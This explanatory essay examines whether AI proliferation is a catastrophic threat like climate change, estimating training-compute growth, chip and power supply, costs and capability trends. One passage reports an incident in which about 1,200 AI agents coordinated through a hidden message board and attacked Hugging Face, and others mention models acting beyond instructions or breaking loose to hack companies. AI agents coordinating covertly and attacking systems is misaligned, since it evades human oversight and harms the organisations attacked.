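# AI growth trends and the claim that AI proliferation is a catastrophic threat like climate change

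## The claim and its terms

In September 2026 the New York Times reporter Chico Harlan asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) had overtaken climate change as a threat to humanity. The experts he cited disagreed with each other. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, thought AI posed the greater risk of ending humanity. Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had written a week earlier that climate change is killing people now, while the danger from AI is hypothetical.

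Stokes has a point about the evidence. Climate scientists can tie emissions to measured warming, and heatwaves have a death toll. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Its risks are still mostly speculation, as Harlan notes, and even the boldest forecasts of extinction tend not to explain how it would happen. People can measure AI's growth, though. The computing power behind leading AI systems, their test scores and the number of organisations able to build them have all risen quickly, so people cite these trends as evidence where a climate campaigner would cite deaths.

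In the Associated Press story *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) reported that concern is rising as models become more powerful, because a stronger model is more useful to a criminal and more dangerous if it acts beyond its instructions. Veiga quoted the AI company Anthropic, which expects risk to grow with capability unless developers and defenders act. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) raised the same argument by asking what AI systems might do a year or two later if they could break loose and hack companies in 2026. The commentator then rejected it, arguing that people still control these systems but have stopped watching them closely enough.

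### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument from growth to catastrophe needs six premises:

1. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, grows exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. Capability grows with it.
3. The number of actors with a given capability grows quickly.
4. More holders of more capable AI means more catastrophic harm.
5. Little restrains the spread.
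6. The resulting threat is comparable to climate change.

People usually assert only part of this argument. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, asserts the sixth premise directly, naming AI and climate change as two "civilisation-scale risks", while Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire*, hold that climate change deserves more fear than AI. "Comparable" is a loose word. Harlan points out that the dangers are similar in kind, since human activity causes both and very large companies steer both. The sixth premise requires them to be similar in size, which is much harder to show.

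Some of the premises could be true and others false. For example, capability could keep rising for a while even if training runs stopped getting bigger. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more compute when they are run.

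Some of the evidence for danger also has little to do with spread. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, relies on an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little human oversight) coordinated through a hidden message board and attacked the company Hugging Face. All of the agents belonged to one developer, OpenAI. The incident is a reason to worry about capable AI, but it is relevant to proliferation only if more developers would mean more such incidents, which would need separate evidence.

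The fourth premise, that more holders means more catastrophe, is the only one that trend data cannot establish. Forecasting harm from the number of holders also requires some account of what they would do and what would hinder them.

### Models, weights, training and inference

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of small, connected processing nodes. Numbers flow through the connections from input to output. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, which is set during training rather than written by a programmer.

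In training, the model processes an example and makes a guess. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

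Inference is the use of a trained model. Someone types a request, and the model applies its weights to produce a reply. One reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, although "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use much more per reply than earlier systems did.

A developer pays to train a model once. Training produces a file of numbers, and a copy of that file is as capable as the original when run on suitable hardware. The price of building a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability available at its release) is therefore a poor guide to the price of having a copy.

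### More builders, more holders, more users

Proliferation can mean growth in the number of actors who can build AI of a given capability, who possess it, or who use it, and these numbers differ greatly.

The number of builders grows as building a model gets cheaper. One way to cut the cost is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from state-of-the-art models. A small research group that does this becomes a builder without paying for a frontier training run. But it still needs someone else's model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier this way.

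The number of holders grows when a model's weights spread beyond its developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, meaning it publishes the weights so that anyone with the hardware can download and run them. A model built by one developer can then have any number of holders, most of whom could never have trained it themselves.

Users are by far the largest group. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Many of them use a website or app that sends their requests to a company's computers, so they never handle the model's weights.

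The distinction matters most for control. In September 2026, as Veiga reported, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. It could block them because the requests passed through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights, and holders can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. An argument that moves from a billion users to a billion unsupervised holders therefore switches between two meanings of "proliferation".

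### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting value x₀ and a yearly factor g, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ × gᵗ

Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. Savings that earn 2 per cent compound interest a year grow exponentially but take 35 years to double.

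The doubling time is the t at which gᵗ reaches 2. Taking logarithms gives ln 2 / ln g in years, and so

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months. One that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 months, or about every 9 months. After four years, the first has grown 625-fold and the second 39-fold. Conversely, a doubling time of d months implies a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/d. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

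*A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans*, an article on the Australian campaign site Vote Climate One, makes a stronger version of the claim. It argues that unchecked positive feedback tends to end in an explosion that transforms or destroys the system. But feedback proportional to a quantity's size produces exponential growth, which is finite at every date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the quantity's percentage growth rate must keep rising, and that requires separate evidence.

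The words "will go on doing so" in the first premise are harder to support than the growth so far, because very different curves look alike at the start. The table follows three invented quantities that start at 1 and reach about 2 after a year. One adds 1 every year, another doubles every year, and the third follows an S-shaped curve that at first grows almost as fast as the doubling one but has a ceiling of 100.

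| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 |

Two or three observations are enough to rule out the straight line if the measurements are good. The other two curves are much harder to tell apart early on. They differ by about 6 per cent in year three, which ordinary measurement error could hide, and by a factor of eleven in year ten. The S-shaped curve follows the formula 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ). When t is small, the term containing 99 is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the result is very nearly 2ᵗ. The ceiling has little visible effect until the curve is well on its way to the halfway mark, which it reaches here between years six and seven.

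The research organisation METR estimates AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses METR's horizons at 80 per cent success for the ten models, out of 32, with "gpt" in their names. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons and extends the line to the end of 2030. An exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so this method gives a growth rate for any data and does not test whether another curve would fit better.

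*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons at 50 per cent success, on the hypothesis that gains from more data and larger models flattened out and a burst of progress in reasoning then kept total capability rising. This fit also has a weakness: it minimises squared error in the horizon rather than its logarithm, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine where the curve bends. Both papers date from February 2026. Refitting the old points will not settle their disagreement, but the horizons of later models might.

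The second premise can also mislead, because exponential growth in an input need not produce exponential growth in the output. If every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points to a test score, exponentially growing compute would raise the score in a straight line. A chart of compute therefore cannot show that AI is "an exponentially growing threat", which is a claim about harm.

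### How much harm counts as catastrophe

The fourth premise contains the phrase "catastrophic harm", which people use for events that differ in size by a factor of more than ten million. A critical incident is a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, within a few years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

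Other writers define catastrophic risk differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens severe disruption of the global order or widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", and treats existential risk as a subset. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed five million people would meet this definition, though five million is far less than a tenth of humanity.

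If the claim is about critical incidents, it is fairly modest, but climate change is still a demanding comparison because deadly heatwaves already meet that threshold. The Spectator Australia article opens with a drone strike in Ukraine that killed three people, in which an onboard chip chose the final target. To match climate change at this level, AI would have to cause much larger events, and regularly.

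The time limit starts to matter at the level of global catastrophe. The same writer cites a World Health Organisation estimate that climate change will kill an extra 250,000 people a year. That makes ten million deaths over forty years, but it would never count as a global catastrophe because the deaths come slowly and stay near a thousandth of humanity. Sudden threats meet this kind of threshold more easily than gradual ones. Some AI disasters might not meet it either. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to Harlan a gradual kind in which people automate one process after another until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong.

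In *A human environmentalism*, the climate writer Bill McKibben reports that Bill Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone and that his best guess is a billion deaths. Losing that many people, about one in eight, within a few years would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could recover.

The Spectator Australia writer's argument requires AI to be an existential threat. He accepts that climate change will cost trillions and displace whole peoples, but ranks AI above it because AI might leave nobody alive. Ord's answer to Harlan was also about what could end humanity, while Stokes was talking about people dying now, so Ord and Stokes can both be right. When threats are judged by whether they could cause extinction, even a small probability matters a great deal, and the argument depends mostly on the estimate of that probability. The Los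 Angeles Times commentator reports that Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, told readers to treat such estimates as "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had examined three routes, through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They concluded that every route required human action and that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, but they did not rule extinction out.

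## How fast training compute grows and whether it can continue

The argument's first premise is that training compute is growing exponentially and will continue to do so. Measurements of this growth are fairly good up to early 2025 but worse after that, because the companies that train the largest models have stopped publishing the figures outsiders need. Whether the growth continues depends on how many chips the world can make, power and pay for, and on how many of them one company can devote to one model.

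### Estimating the size of a training run

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, so 1e25 FLOP is 10^25 operations. Developers rarely publish the total for a leading model, so outsiders estimate it, usually in one of two ways.

One way is to count the arithmetic that the training requires. The count depends on the model's parameters, which are mostly its weights, and on the tokens in its training text, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its guess (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the error. This gives

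training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 1e12 × 2e13 = 1.2e26 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them the formula should count only the parameters used.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model so common that analysts use it as a unit of computing power. Each has a peak speed of about 9.89e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation over 100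 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the run comes to

100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.4e26 FLOP

Rounding the peak speed up to 1e15 gives 3.5e26.

Utilisation is usually the least certain number in this calculation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections. For reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, they assumed 5 to 20 per cent. At 15 per cent utilisation, the example run above falls to 1.3e26 FLOP. They also assumed that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, the example run's 240 million chip-hours would cost between $360 million and $720 million.

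When neither method is feasible, analysts can estimate a model's compute from its test scores by comparing it with models whose compute they know. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes this as a fallback. This is a drawback when testing the second premise, because a compute estimate based on test scores cannot be independent evidence that more compute raises those scores.

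### Fivefold growth a year

The most widely used measurements come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models. Its *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. The sample consists of models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out.

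Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year for growth in training compute. The difference compounds. Over five years, growth at 4x multiplies compute by 1,024 and growth at 6x multiplies it by 7,776.

Longer records show slightly slower growth. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, it found 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Two years of data are hardly enough to distinguish a boom from a marked slowdown, so a claim that the trend has changed in the past year or two would need very good data to support it.

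The Stanford report gives a different figure for "the computing power behind these models", 3.3x a year since 2022, but this is the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips. The largest training run can grow at a different rate for a while, since it uses only a small part of that stock.

In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into three parts. Because the parts multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

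| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | about 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6x, whereas the direct estimate for the same period is 4.2x. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because it does not know the number of chips, the length of the run and the type of chip for every model. Utilisation might be a fourth source of growth. It rose about 1.1x a year among the 22 models that had an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample and the effect were too small.

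Nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips for longer, which costs money. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $52 billion in five years. Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips have become better value. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. The improvement comes in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and does about 200 times as much work.

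### What the series leaves out

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model with a training compute estimate above 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Its successor, Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, roughly one and a half times the worked example above. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

At 5x a year from that starting point, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5e27 FLOP. A run may have reached that size, but there are no published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers don't release the weights. According to the Stanford report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI's headline figure for growth "since 2020"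 therefore rests mostly on models from before mid-2025.

GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on expanding post-training on a smaller model. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to keep to that pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. GPT-5 alone does not break a trend that covers five models at a time, but it shows that a leading developer will train with less compute when it sees a cheaper way to get a better product. The growth of the largest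 run therefore depends on business decisions as well as on hardware.

The series also covers only final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Before a final run, developers spend compute on small experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings, the shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent if one family of video models, whose compute is especially uncertain, is excluded. These are also shares of dollars spent. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs' share of the actual computation is probably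 somewhat higher.

Serving customers takes still more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in total for research, training and inference. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s could perform all of Grok 4's training arithmetic in about nine days.

This makes the trend in final runs a rather loose guide to how much computing goes into AI. A company could double its experiments and inference without increasing the compute used in its largest run. It could also keep its final runs growing for a time without buying more chips, by giving them a larger share of its research compute. Raising the share used for one run from a tenth to a half would give a one-time fivefold increase, equal to one year of the trend.

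### How long a run is worth making

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and this source of growth is the most likely to end soon. A two-year run is physically possible, but it would commit the developer to the chips and training methods available when it starts. Both improve fast enough that a competitor who starts later can finish first or get a better model.

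A simple model gives the best length for a training run. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year, and a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that starts L years before that date gets L years of computing, but its chips and methods are only e^(−rL) times as efficient as those available at the end. Its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress raises efficiency 3x a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35x a year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

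Among 38 large language models released since 2020, training time grew about 1.4x a year. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimates a median date of May 2027 for runs to reach the limit. The interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth falls from 5x a year to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6x. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a similar estimate, based on 19 models with known compute and duration. Their training compute grew 4.8x a year, but would have grown only 3.2x if run length had stayed constant. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites. If algorithmic progress slowed from 3x to 2x a year, the best run length in the simple model would also rise, to about a year.

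### Chip supply

When runs stop getting longer, further growth has to come from more and better chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it grew about 6x. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

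These are new additions. The total stock grew faster, at 3.3x a year from 2022 by Epoch AI's estimate, because the early surge in sales was so large compared with the few chips already installed. If additions grow 2.5x a year and the old chips keep running, growth in the stock will slow towards 2.5x as well. This seems to be happening, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6x in the latest year. However, *AI scaling* also lists a sharp jump in quarterly shipments of the AI chips that Broadcom makes for Google, which doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

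If training compute grows 5x a year and the supply of compute grows 2.5x, a training run's share of the supply doubles every year. That cannot continue for long, and how long depends on the starting share. In You's reference case, chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2e29 FLOP in a year. A run the size of Grok 4 would use 0.25 per cent of that. The table starts from this share and applies the two growth rates.

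| Years from start | Largest run (FLOP) | World's chips, one year's work (FLOP) | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | 2.0e29 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 2.5e27 | 5.0e29 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.3e28 | 1.3e30 | 1% |
| 3 | 6.3e28 | 3.1e30 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.6e30 | 2.0e31 | 8% |
| 7 | 3.9e31 | 1.2e32 | 32% |
| 9 | 9.8e32 | 7.6e32 | 128% |

Before the ninth year, the run would need more compute than all the AI chips in the world could supply. A single developer would have to stop much earlier, since it owns or rents only part of that supply. OpenAI had roughly 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. A developer with 15 per cent of the world's compute would reach its limit between the second and third year if it gave a tenth of its share to one run, and just before the fifth year if it gave half. The dates depend just as much on the run's starting share of the world's compute. If somebody has trained a model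 with 2.5e27 FLOP on the supply of early 2026, all these dates come about 2.3 years sooner.

A developer can postpone the limit on its compute growth by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and You argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are doing this. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about 3x in 2025. If the two companies start with a combined 20 per cent and keep growing at 4x while the world grows at 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. You calls this a naive illustration, but later figures are consistent with its direction. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It has also agreed to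 rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor.

### One site, one run

The size of the largest data centre also matters, because splitting a training run between distant sites is harder than keeping it in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

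If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 1.4e28 FLOP, 28 times as much as Grok 4. A run that began in November 2026 would end in August 2027, almost exactly when a 5x-a-year trend extended from Grok 4's release reaches that size. The trend can therefore continue until then on hardware that already exists, provided the site is used for nothing else during the run.

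Keeping to the trend is harder the year after. *Trends in AI* expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Running it for nine months would give 3.5e28 FLOP by the autumn, when the trend would require over 9e28. To stay on the trend, a developer would need a bigger site, several sites working together, or less precise arithmetic, which is already in use. Denain and Wu count the H800's peak speed as about one and a half times higher for a model trained with 8-bit numbers, though that alone would not close the gap.

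### Memory, packaging and power

Making more AI chips requires more high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as well as more processors. The memory feeds data to the processor quickly, and the packaging joins the two into one unit. Venkat Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited AI chip output in 2025. Memory made up 63 per cent of chip component costs by 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

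Manufacturers can relieve such shortages by building factories, and the supply of chips grew by 2.5x a year despite them. But the shortages make a sudden return to the 6x growth of 2023 less likely. The trend also depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost all of the leading AI chips. An earthquake or a war could therefore interrupt the trend, which a memory shortage probably won't do.

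Power capacity has grown along with the chips. The Stanford report puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, similar to the peak demand of New York state. OpenAI's own capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power tripled each year while its compute roughly quadrupled, so compute per watt rose by about a third a year. If efficiency improved at the same rate worldwide, compute growth of 2.5x a year would require power to grow about 1.9x a year. After five years, AI data centres would need almost 700 gigawatts, about 23 times New York state's peak demand.

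*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that rules on land, energy production and construction time would slow the growth in chips. GPT-5 was smaller than its predecessor, but that was because of OpenAI's choice of training method, and the record size for a site has continued to double. The post may have been right that these constraints will slow growth, but too early in its timing. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so developers have to start in 2026 on what they want to use in 2028, and any shortage of power will show up in their construction plans before it affects the models.

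### Paying for it

Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, that own most of the large data centres. Their capital spending has been growing about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put 2026 spending at nearly $700 billion and noted that not all of it buys chips immediately, because some goes to maintaining existing systems and to leases and power contracts for future capacity.

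If the supply of computing power grows 2.5x a year and a dollar buys 1.49x as much of it each year, spending has to grow by 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7x a year, which is where the 70 per cent comes from. You estimates that total AI investment in 2026 will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. Another four years at the same pace would bring it to about $8 trillion in 2030. The supply column in the table above is based on the assumption that this growth continues for five years beyond that.

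Companies can no longer pay for such growth from what they earn. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. But in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, and growth like that makes lenders more willing to lend.

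Revenue from customers pays for AI chips, but a chip serving customers can't be used for training at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A developer with paying customers waiting will be more reluctant to reserve a whole data centre for training for nine months.

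Training text could also run short. The Stanford report cites projections that developers will exhaust the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that AI-written text can fully replace it in pre-training. Under the first formula for training compute, if the number of tokens were fixed, pre-training compute could grow only through adding parameters or reusing the same text. Post-training depends less on human text, so developers might put the extra compute there, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

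### To 2030

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says of the growth in compute, cost and power that "these trends appear set to continue through 2030". The Epoch AI analyst You thinks that the growth of frontier compute is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch AI publishes its analysts' commentary without necessarily endorsing it, so it isn't contradicting itself, but readers who quote "Epoch AI" for either view should know about the other.

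Once OpenAI and Anthropic have taken most of the chips that others now use, You argues, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing at 4x a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. People who expect that speedup have a consistent case for continued scaling, but they cannot then use the scaling as evidence for the speedup.

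You's forecast does not include a sudden stop. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers would keep training new models. The table shows how much the growth rate matters. All three rows assume that the compute used in the largest training run grows 5x a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027, when it reaches 1.25e28 FLOP, a little less than Colossus 2 could do in nine months.

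| Growth per year after mid-2027 | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x, as since 2020 | 1.6e30 | 3,125 |
| 2.5x, in step with chip supply | 2.0e29 | 390 |
| 1.5x, from better-value chips alone | 4.2e28 | 84 |

On the top row, a single run in 2030 would need about an eighth of a year's work by all the world's AI chips, assuming that supply keeps growing at 2.5x. OpenAI had about that share of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. A run that large is possible if two companies come to control most of the world's compute and investors keep increasing their spending by 70 per cent a year, but much less plausible if either condition fails.

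Growth of 5x a year until about 2027 seems plausible, since much of the hardware is in place. From 2028, sustaining that rate would require a growing share of the world's chips and money each year, and some slowdown before 2030 looks more likely than not. Growth of 2.5x a year would still be exponential, with compute doubling every nine months. The first premise could therefore still be true as worded, but a forecast that assumed 5x would be eight times too high by mid-2030.

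## How fast capability grows

The second premise is that capability grows along with training compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, but capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct a measure. The same models can show different trends on different measures. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved linearly since late 2024. The length of the tasks they can finish has grown exponentially. Scores on a single test typically stay near zero for a while, climb steeply and then flatten out near 100 per cent.

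### What more compute buys

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling laws for neural language models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute:

loss = k × compute^(−b)

The exponent b was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The starting loss in the table is 1.

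| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

The last row matches the growth in frontier training compute since 2020. By this formula alone, a 10,000-fold increase cuts the loss by 37 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the compute, which is 8.6 years of growth at 5x a year or 15 years at 2.5x. Developers therefore need exponentially growing compute to keep improving their models at a steady rate.

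Researchers have to test models directly to find out what they can do, because loss is only a rough guide. A small improvement in prediction may be the difference between code that fails and code that runs. Compute is also a rough guide, because developers find ways to get more from the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

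### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because they are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into one score per model. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, along with a steepness s, and finds the values that best fit this formula across all the results:

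expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Models from 2023 and 2026 may have no useful test in common, but Epoch AI can place them on one scale because models released in between share some tests with each. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

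Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The November 2026 update still gives 14. A rough check on the individual scores gives similar rates. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, scored 137.6 almost two years later, a rise of 5.8 points a year. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose from 136.6 to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

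When Epoch AI compared periods instead of types of model, it found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The 6 points a year is therefore not the rate for the whole field before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautioned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

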